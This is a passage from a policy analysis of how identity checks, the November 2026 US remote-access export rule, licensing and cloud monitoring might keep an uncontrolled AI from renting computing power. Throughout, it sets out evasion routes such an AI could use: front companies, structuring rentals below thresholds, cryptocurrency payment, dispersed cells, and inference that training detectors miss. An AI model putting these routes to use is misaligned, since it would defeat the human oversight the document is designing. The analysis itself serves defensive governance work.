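Providers often don't deal with customers directly, though all of the above assumes that they do. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide to the newer companies that rent out AI chips, describes brokers who find machines for a fee, platforms that help owners market their hardware, and marketplaces where many owners offer compute to many buyers. The owner of the machines may know little about the person using them, and the renter may know equally little about the owner. *Hydra Host*, a review of one such broker by Nanos,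 Nishball and Patel, found that much of the information needed to identify the provider supplying the chips was missing.

The 2024 rule would have required foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and US providers to end their dealings with resellers over malicious activity. These requirements would have given careless resellers a reason to improve. They would have been less effective against a reseller that attracts customers mainly by not checking who they are, unless the provider monitored it.

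Peer-to-peer markets divide the responsibility further. On some, individual owners rent out H100s by the minute for around $2 an hour, and renters can pay in Bitcoin. Each owner might have only a few machines and no staff to examine identity documents. The market's operator is better placed to check them, so a rule would have to treat the operator as a provider even though it owns none of the hardware.

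Customers who pay in cryptocurrency avoid the identity check that a bank has normally done on a cardholder. The 2024 rule would have made providers record foreign customers' wallet addresses. Bitcoin payments are public, so investigators could trace the money from a suspicious rental, perhaps to a known theft or to an exchange that had checked its customer's identity. Often, though, they would be tracing it after the AI had already used the servers.

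An AI could also keep each rental below the threshold. This method, known as structuring, began with bank customers who split large sums across several accounts or days after US law made banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines the equivalent for AI training. A developer could train a model in stages, moving the partly trained weights from one provider to the next, or run parts of the job at several providers at once and exchange updates between them. It could also disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist propose that providers measure each job and report large ones, under anonymous customer identifiers, to a central body that looks for pieces of the same training run.

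Their optimism rests on assumptions that fit training a model better than running copies of a finished one. They assume that fewer than ten providers can handle a leading training run and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They also write that providers already have to verify their customers, which is doubtful in the United States because the 2024 rule remains unfinished. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, unlike the parts of a training run, which must pass weights or updates to each other.

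SemiAnalysis counted about 100 companies renting out graphics processors in 2025, mostly competing for the same customers. If an AI spread 30,000 H100s evenly among 100 providers, each would see a customer renting 300 chips, which would take about two years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. Sharing customer information would help the providers add up these rentals. Egan and Heim note that US competition law may restrict such sharing, and they suggest private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. But if the AI used a different front at each provider, no names would match, and the providers would have to compare payment sources or internet addresses instead.

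### Whether paid access can be closed

Researchers argued about this in 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to copy itself and adapt could become impossible to remove. Segerie reasoned that if a graphics processor costs $1 an hour, what matters is whether the AI can steadily earn that much, because it can then pay for copies that earn more.

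Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was sceptical. In a comment in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the more labour such AIs had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He asked whether they were supposed to get money from crime and then buy compute legitimately. He thought the crime would be hard to prevent but that paying for compute would be "relatively easy to stop", though he did not say how.

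Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that it didn't look easy, because governments would have to control who buys or rents single servers with eight H100s. He imagined a model with 5 terabytes of weights, which might fit on eight to twelve such servers. Each server would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next, sending only a small amount of data for each token (a word or part of a word). He therefore thought an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second might be enough if the AI could tolerate some delay. In a later calculation in the thread, for a model twice that size spread over 20 servers, the connection was borderline. It could carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second, and at half that rate the chips would be working at 20 to 25% of capacity.

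Twelve servers would take more than six years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. One commenter reported renting three such servers the week before without any identity check. This is one person's experience in 2024, but it suggests that Greenblatt's worry was a practical one.

In a separate reply, Hjalmar Wijk of METR argued more broadly that people could not easily keep AIs from getting any chips at all. He said that there were many untracked processors around the world, including gaming cards, and that he could rent or buy them from many places with minimal checks. An AI could recruit people to buy cards in shops or set up fake AI start-ups. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep laxer ones to attract business. Wijk thought the AI could then divide its operation into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that the discovery of one would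 not expose the others.

However, he did not expect uncontrolled AIs to obtain even 5% of the world's graphics processors. He thought that governments and companies could shut them out of most of the supply, increasingly so as sellers handled newer chips with more care. Ngo's remark about payment is plausible for thousands of accelerators but much less so for a dozen servers, so Ngo and Wijk may disagree less than it first appears. Identity checks could limit an AI to a few servers instead of a large data centre. To keep it from having even one, governments would need to require checks on every customer, domestic or foreign, however little they rent, at every seller in every country where an AI could find a person or company to act on its behalf.

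### The privacy objection

Checks that broad would mostly affect people who have nothing to do with AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, raised this issue in its comments on the 2024 proposal, though it supported the aim of tracking malicious use of cloud services. According to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, providers would have to ask Americans for documents simply to establish that they were not foreign. Providers would also have to keep, for long periods, foreign customers' payment details and a record of each time those customers used their accounts, which might conflict with European data protection law.

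CDT's main legal objection was that the reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a US law that bars providers from giving the government subscribers' email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. The proposed rule would have required providers to hand over those details about customers whose models might be useful for cyberattacks, a description CDT considered broad enough to cover many models. CDT asked Commerce to drop the compulsory disclosure, limit it to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how the rule could be compatible with the Act.

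Egan and Heim had already answered part of this objection in 2023. Under their scheme, the provider uses chip-hours and other billing information it already has, and never looks at a customer's code or data. Allison and Triolo thought officials could also defend the 2024 rule as narrow, because at first only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models. Both are reasonable answers to a fear of mass surveillance of what people compute, but they don't address CDT's complaint about subscriber details. Allison and Triolo's argument also fails if the aim is to catch an AI renting one server.

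Egan and Heim suggested a tiered system, with light identity checks for everyone and full investigation only above the threshold. A provider could make the lower tier less intrusive by checking a passport, deleting the copy and keeping only a note that the customer had passed. That would address much of CDT's objection to keeping records for a long time. But investigators who had uncovered one front would have fewer records to help them find the AI's other accounts.

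## Licences for renting and exporting large amounts of computing power

A licensing requirement makes it illegal to rent out or export large amounts of computing power until a government agency approves the transaction. With only an identity check, the seller decides whom to serve and can start once the customer's documents are in order. A licensing agency can refuse a customer whose documents are all genuine if it doubts the stated purpose or thinks the risk is too great, and it can attach conditions to its approval. Because all applications go to one office, officials can also compare them, whereas competing cloud providers cannot easily compare their customers.

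The US export rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is close to a licensing system for renting computing power. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. An uncontrolled AI might want the same chips in the same data centres, but most of the rule depends on a customer's links to particular countries.

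### How the November 2026 rule works

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China or Macau. These companies still seemed able to rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there began serving China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology.

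The new section 744.24 of the export regulations gets around this by controlling the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", a measure of the chips' total computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case. The only exemption is for data centres that provide the compute purely for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must report these arrangements to BIS.

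The supplier or the data centre's operator applies for the licence, not the customer who rents the machines. An operator that buys chips lawfully may need a licence later if it starts serving a restricted company above the threshold, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer even though the machines haven't moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever has the equipment, including an operator that played no part in importing it. Jones Day explains that suppliers must warn recipients about this.

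The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which are connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If linked data centres were not covered, an operator could stay under the threshold by giving a customer a few hundred chips at each of several sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unresolved whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers.

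The licence requirement also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if the exporter has reason to know that a data centre's customer is training AI models for a restricted company or supplying models to one. A Singaporean AI firm with a client in Shanghai could therefore trigger it. Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them.

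A supplier can't avoid the requirement by failing to ask. Being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable counts as knowing about it, as in the 2024 proposal. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. Ignorance usually protects a supplier, but under this presumption it counts against the supplier, which would be useful in a rule aimed at AI.

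Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that reading the term as more than 12 million TPP may be reasonable.

BIS also announced a new interpretation of the 2023 control. It now says the control has always covered chips for any data centre, however small, where a restricted company uses more than half of the total compute. Companies that understood it differently may have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS has told violators to report themselves.

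A separate provision requires a licence for sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. This requirement has no compute threshold and applies whatever the chips are for. It exempts recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to an overview in the National Law Review (2026), these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the number and power of the chips.

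### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so doubling the number of multiply-accumulates gives the number of single operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from getting a higher score because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

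Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Using the more exact figure of 15,832 for each H100, the National Law Review calculates that

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so a group of 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each, exceeds the threshold. With newer and faster chips it takes fewer, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s.

If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and costs $30,000, the whole group needs about 1.1 megawatts and costs about $23 million. Renting it at $2 per chip-hour would cost $13 million a year. These assumptions are rough, but they show how small the threshold is by industry standards. In May 2025, BIS directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 7,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

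For an uncontrolled AI, 758 H100s would be a substantial base that could support about 7,600 of Karnofsky's AI workers. The rule also measures capacity at a given moment, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold for identity checks adds up use over time. A customer renting 758 H100s would exceed 12 million TPP on the first day but take about ten months to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. Because TPP depends only on the hardware, it counts machines that run finished models as well as those that train new ones.

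### The AI Diffusion Rule and the missing statute

The November rule replaced a much broader system that never operated. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exports to any user in any country, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities. An exporter could send a recipient chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre operators could also apply for general approval to build abroad, with limits on how many of their chips they could place in different countries.

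The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule's text states that the old one "has never been enforced".

The older rule would have been somewhat better suited to restraining an uncontrolled AI. A front company in Poland, which was not on the list of exempt allies, would have needed a licence to import several thousand H100s even if it had no connection to China. But a company in Germany or Japan could have imported them without one, and the rule did not require permission to rent chips in the United States.

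BIS may also lack any legal power to control remote access. The law behind its export controls dates from 2018 and does not mention cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter by extending that law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported in mid-November that it had not become law. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data-centre operator challenging the November rule in court could point to that support and to BIS's earlier advice.

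Congress may still provide the authority through another bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act has provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely accessing advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to Eastland, it would also block sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in an updated draft as permanent. Either version would strengthen a control directed at China without making it depend on scale alone.

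### When the customer is an AI

Suppose an uncontrolled AI works through a Dutch company whose director and shareholders are all Dutch. The table compares how the November rule would treat that company, a Chinese-owned company and an American one.

| Customer | Request | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company | Rent 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company | Rent 500 H100s in Norway | Only if it uses more than half of the data centre's compute |
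| Dutch front for an AI | Rent 1,000 H100s in Norway | No |
| Dutch front for an AI | Rent 1,000 H100s in Texas | No, because nobody has exported the chips |
| Dutch front for an AI | Buy eight H100s for use in Malaysia | Yes, with few exceptions |
| American front for an AI | Buy eight H100s for use in Malaysia | No, but the supplier must report the sale |

An AI would have little reason to use a Chinese front company if a Dutch one could rent the same machines without a licence. The Dutch company could even rent 100,000 H100s in Norway, as long as it did not train or supply models for a restricted company. The headquarters test serves the rule's own purpose reasonably well because a Chinese AI company, unlike an AI, usually has a legal home and owners whom investigators can trace.

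The licence requirement for the five countries would cover more purchases, since a Dutch or Brazilian company would need permission even for a small one. But the officials reviewing the application would look for diversion to China. They consider US national security, the country's export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. A small trading firm in Kuala Lumpur with a plausible business and no Chinese investors might well get its licence. It could also avoid applying by renting from an American-owned data centre already in Malaysia.

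Some of the rule's effects might hinder an AI by accident. Foreign data centres that buy American chips now have a strong reason to ask every large customer who owns and controls it. Holland & Knight reads this duty as covering control as well as ownership, which matters for an AI that directs a company without owning shares. A front who can't say who is in charge might lose the contract. But the data centre only needs to know whether the people in control have links to a restricted country, so a Dutch director who appears to run the company would normally pass the check.

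BIS could act against a front company it knew about, for example by adding it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 BIS listed seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. According to a *New York Times* investigation they cite, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said that it had followed proper procedure. An AI's front company would probably attract less attention than Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling.

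Rentals inside the United States are the largest gap. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, concerns foreign adversaries who use American cloud providers. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a system of voluntary reports to the Commerce Department, and providers would not need permission to serve anyone.

### A licence based on scale

To cover the Dutch front company, a licence requirement would have to depend on how much compute a customer controls, whatever its nationality. Customers would apply to a national agency, and providers could not supply compute above a set threshold to a customer without a valid licence. Export law could not impose this requirement on machines that never leave the country, so Congress would need to pass a new statute, and other governments would need their own laws.

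TPP would be a practical unit for the threshold because chip sellers already calculate it and it accounts for faster hardware. The agency would add up everything a customer rents from all providers, and probably everything it owns, since a customer near the limit could otherwise buy more machines. The AI Diffusion Rule's two levels could serve as a model. According to JD Supra, exporters using the rule's small-quantity exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, and the annual limit was 26.9 million. A licensing scheme for compute could likewise require notice at 3.2 million TPP and permission at 12 million, with only identity checks for smaller customers.

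Better software would weaken this threshold like any other. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the government would have to lower the threshold from 758 H100s to 28 after three years to keep the limit at 7,600 workers, and a small company might rent 28 H100s. Continuing to license large customers would be more realistic, but the licences would become less and less effective against an efficient AI.

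The agency would also need evidence of what the machines are for. US export programmes show how much officials can demand before giving approval. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an approval scheme for foreign data centres in 2024, it promised a "thorough" review that could require details of the centres' customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The criteria reproduced by CustomsMobile included a record of secure operation, or a credible plan for it, and no ties to foreign military or intelligence users. BIS has since removed that scheme. In January 2026, a BIS rule on chip exports to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) required recipients to show that they had sufficient security procedures. It also required independent laboratories in the United States to test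 the chips.

None of these conditions would reveal that an AI was directing the company. To check for this, an agency would ask for customer contracts, tax records and payrolls, then visit the office and talk to the engineers. An AI can write a convincing business plan, but it would find it harder to produce several years of tax returns and employees who understand what the company does. A real business that an AI had gradually taken over would have both, so the agency should also ask which AI agents can order or manage machines and who approves their decisions.

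Every licence should name a person who is responsible for the machines and has the authority and technical means to switch them off. Officials should meet that person and, where possible, watch them demonstrate a shutdown. Anyone acting as a front for an AI would then have to justify a $13 million computing bill to the government in person. Some people would do so for enough money, but the AI would need to find one for each licence, or split its machines among several fronts, each below the licensing threshold.

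A licence should also expire, perhaps after a year. Renewal would let officials compare the original plan with the company's accounts and ask about any large increase in use. Expiry would also end access by default if the responsible person left, died or stopped cooperating. If new capacity required a fresh review, an AI could not use a modest licence to expand without limit.

Fines and prison sentences do not deter an AI in the way they deter people, so penalties would have to fall on the person named in the licence and on providers who serve unlicensed customers. The November rule's presumption of knowledge would work well here, because a provider that could not produce a licence number for a customer above the threshold would be liable even if it had never asked for one.

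How strictly licences limit access depends on the officials who issue them. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China. Governments balance security against trade and diplomacy, so an applicant that promised jobs and investment might get a licence despite weak answers about who was in charge.

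### Industry's objections

Lawyers advising the industry have complained most about ambiguity, and their complaint is justified for the November rule. Operators have 90 days to obtain a licence for a "significant volume" of compute, but nobody has defined that term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers and may have to renegotiate contracts to learn what their customers' customers are doing. BIS also claims that its reading of the 2023 control was always the law, so companies cannot be sure that the current wording will keep its meaning.

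Better drafting could fix much of this. A licence based on scale would also avoid the hardest question in the November rule, which is whether a company several contracts away has a parent in China. Providers would mainly need to count the chips each customer uses, which they already do for billing. The agency would take over the difficult work of judging purpose and control, but it would have far more applicants, most of them harmless.

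The fee for a licence would probably matter less than the delay. At $2 per chip-hour, a $100,000 fee would be less than 1% of the yearly rent on 758 H100s, but keeping those chips idle for 90 days while waiting for a decision would cost the owner about $3.3 million. A fixed deadline for decisions and quick renewals for established companies would reduce this cost. Automatic approval after the deadline would be a poor solution, because an AI could then benefit from a backlog.

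More broadly, industry argues that controls drive customers to foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), which addressed an earlier chip rule, put overseas sales at more than 80% of the US industry's total and argued that this revenue pays for the research that keeps it ahead. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a congressman who voted in 1998 for tighter controls on satellite exports, says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and warns that the same could happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

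Those shipments show that Chinese buyers have an alternative, but not how much of the growth the controls caused. The satellite comparison also applies best to a licence attached to American products. If a country licensed all large rentals, regardless of who made the chips, a customer there couldn't avoid the licence by switching to Huawei. It could still rent in a country that required no licence, and an uncontrolled AI could do this easily because it doesn't need to be near its servers. If only the United States required a licence, American providers would lose business without the AI being denied much compute. The licence would be much harder to avoid if the other countries with large data centres also required it.

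## Monitoring what rented computers do, and cutting off access

Identity checks and licences mostly apply before a customer starts computing. Once the machines are running, the cloud provider still controls the building and the network, so it can monitor how the chips behave and switch them off. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should use both abilities. In their scheme, providers would record how much computing power customers use, check that this use complies with the rules and cut off customers who break them. The scheme is aimed mainly at large AI developers, but the paper's examples of systems that a provider might disable include an AI that behaves like a computer worm.

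### What a provider can see

Providers generally don't read a customer's code or data without permission unless they need to keep their machines working or the law requires it. They still collect a good deal of information for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it can reveal | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated, their connections and hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly, because the provider assigns the machines and bills for them |
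| Electricity use | How hard the chips are working, and sometimes on what | Yes, but usually at a cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic | Which servers are working together, and whether machines elsewhere are taking part | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Whether the work is steady or comes in bursts | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and model weights | Exactly what the customer is running | The provider doesn't normally see these |

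Some customers rent "bare-metal" servers, on which they run all the software themselves. This makes activity inside the chips hard to measure, although the provider still controls the network.

### Working out the type of job

The simplest clue that a customer is training a large model is the hardware it rents. A customer with tens of thousands of linked accelerators is much more likely than others to be doing so. Training is also recognisable because the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the outside world. Inference tends to be more variable. Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they are doing, so that the provider can compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate any mismatch.

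Heim and colleagues were cautious about how well such monitoring would work. Software trained on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but studies in this field had mostly used jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

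Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a broader range of hardware and included customers who try to hide what they are doing. They recorded nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the software.

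The software also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that were not training. At that rate, if a provider ran 10,000 jobs and ten of them were secret training runs, the software would flag about 306 other jobs along with those ten. The provider could reduce these false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but would then miss more of the secret training runs.

Whoever controls a machine's software may be able to fake such readings. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured electric current with a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. After they trained the detector on examples of disguised training, it caught at least 99% of cases for three of four disguises it had not seen. It caught 48 to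 88% for the fourth, but at least 98% after they added a special rule. They tested only one chip, and a regulator using this method would need physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site.

An AI that rents servers would usually find the readings hard to fake, because the provider collects them. An AI that had taken over its own company's systems might be able to fake them, as in Karnofsky's story of a server farm that only appears to be earning profits. In that case, an inspector's own probe or electricity meter would be more useful.

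Neither experiment addresses the main problem with an AI that only runs copies of itself, which is that the AI is doing inference and both detectors are designed to flag training. Even a perfect detector would correctly label the job as inference and raise no alarm.

### Measuring how much computing a customer uses

A provider can estimate the size of a job without knowing its type. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

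FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. A customer might rent 760 H100s, just above the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, and use them at 40% of their peak for 30 days. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, the customer would perform

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 760 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

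Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. At the rate in the example, a customer would take more than ten years to perform that many operations, or over four years at full speed. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the threshold in 90 days at 34% utilisation would take around 60,000 H100s. With the peak speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000, still 50 times as many as in the example.

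The order also required companies to report computing clusters that had fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. The 760 chips have less than 1% of that capacity, yet at 40% utilisation they could run about 3,000 of Karnofsky's workers.

A much bigger base could also have gone unreported. An AI using 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, but the reporting threshold counted only the operations used to train a model. An AI running a finished model could have continued indefinitely without reaching it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same omission in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and in Britain's non-statutory code. Lowering these thresholds would catch smaller training runs but still not cover inference.

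Measuring capacity, as the November 2026 export rule does, works better against an AI running copies of itself than counting operations does. Chips often spend much of their time during inference waiting for data from memory, so utilisation can be low. At 10% utilisation, the customer with 760 H100s would need more than 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Telling unwanted inference from ordinary business

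Counting inference would bring in many legitimate companies. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider whether providers could detect dangerous uses by looking for unusual patterns of computing. Their example is an AI that searches software for security flaws, which can take a lot of inference. They doubt that this would stand out, or continue to stand out, from customers' other computing. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing and would have to run any such system. Their doubt still seems reasonable, because a security firm looking for flaws in its clients' software would produce much the same pattern as a criminal.

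An uncontrolled AI would be even harder to identify if its copies spent their time writing code, answering email and trading shares, because many companies rent chips to run AI agents that do the same things. A workload that stays constant day and night might look odd, since chatbots get busier when their users are awake, but a company processing a large archive of documents would also have a constant workload.

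Goemans and colleagues think combining several signals is more promising. If automated checks found signs of dangerous content and the customer's use of inference also rose sharply, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected records. It would not inspect them if the activity fitted the known business of a customer whose identity it had verified. This exception makes sense for a legitimate security firm, but it would also protect a front company that an AI had set up with a suitable business.

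Checking content is also much easier when the provider runs the model for the customer. An AI agent without a copy of its own weights would be using such a service, so the company hosting the model could examine its requests. An AI running its own copy on rented hardware would be much harder to monitor this way. Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet investigated in depth whether monitoring by cloud providers is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

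Ansari is more positive about the available technology. Of 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater scored seven of the methods and agreed on five. They also assume that the organisation running the model cooperates, and Ansari considers none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. An uncontrolled AI on rented servers would also be running its own model and would have strong reasons not to cooperate. It could choose an open-weight model and retrain it to remove any safeguards built into the weights. That would leave only controls outside the model, such as the provider's power to close the account.

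A provider may therefore learn more from examining a customer's business than from monitoring the chips. A company running inference on 760 H100s should be able to show its product and some of its customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar check, which compares a customer's declared use with company registers and accounts. They rate its effectiveness as low because a determined buyer could set up or acquire a front company with a plausible need for the chips.

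### Provisioning audits and shared records

The same researchers propose provisioning audits, which check how much computing power a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. They designed the audits to enforce a possible export control limiting what foreign providers may sell to customers outside the United States. No export agency uses the method yet.

The provider would collect its records of which machines each customer used and for how long, its bills, and any measurements of utilisation or power. It would apply the formula to every job, using a standard assumption where it had not measured utilisation, and total the results for each customer. After checking the totals against the hours it had billed, it would report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the audits to heavy users in high-risk countries because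 they are fairly intrusive. An uncontrolled AI could rent anywhere, so a version aimed at AI would have to drop the country restriction.

Reporting twice a year would also be too slow. An AI that rented servers just after one report could use them for six months before the next report listed them. Providers could instead report within a day whenever a customer's capacity passed a set level or grew unusually fast.

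An audit based on bills would miss an AI that had broken into a provider's systems and was using machines nobody had rented. The auditor could look for this by comparing the whole data centre's electricity use with the hours billed. A group of 760 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which would be noticeable in a small data centre but might be lost in the normal variation of a very large one.

Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud, so that customers cannot avoid detection by splitting their work among several providers. The arrangement would have to include the smaller providers, since an AI could rent from any that stayed out.

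### Privacy law and confidential computing

European data protection law restricts how companies use information about individuals, but is usually less strict about information on other companies. Heim and colleagues therefore expect few privacy problems if monitoring covers only the handful of firms that train the largest models. Their argument is weaker if monitoring also covers inference and small customers, some of whom are individuals. As Ansari points out, monitoring each request to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

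Customers can also prevent a provider from seeing their work at all. Confidential computing uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do many data-centre processors from Intel and AMD. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it, so a general ban would be hard to justify.

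Even when a customer uses confidential computing, the provider can still see how many chips the customer has, how long they run and how much electricity they use. Providers could therefore still measure the size of an AI's base and turn it off. Confidential computing could even help them, because the protected area can produce a signed statement about what it is running without revealing anything else. A government could require large customers to use such statements to prove which model they had loaded. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use. Even a reliable statement that a company was running a popular open-weight model would not show who was giving the model instructions.

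### Who may order a suspension

A provider can suspend customers who break its terms of service, and it could add conditions about AI to those terms. It doesn't need a court order or a new law to do this, but it loses revenue with each suspension and may prefer to wait for proof.

The US government's powers have large gaps. Heim and colleagues explain that Executive Order 14110 and the unfinished 2024 rule would have let officials restrict foreign customers' access only in response to malicious hacking. They found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous. The powers also did not cover risks from customers inside the United States.

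Two older laws help only a little. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad control over dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from American companies but gives them no clear way to check the answers. If an AI rented computers through an American front company, officials would probably need evidence of an ordinary crime, such as fraud or hacking, before they could ask a court to act.

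Heim and colleagues call for a law specifying when customers may use large amounts of computing power, who decides on a suspension and how the government communicates with providers. To deal with an uncontrolled AI, the law would also need an emergency procedure. A named official could suspend access for a few days while a court reviewed the evidence, and every large provider would need someone on duty at all hours to carry out the order. Other countries would need similar laws, because a Norwegian company is not obliged to follow an American official's order about machines in Norway.

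### How fast a cut-off works, and what it leaves running

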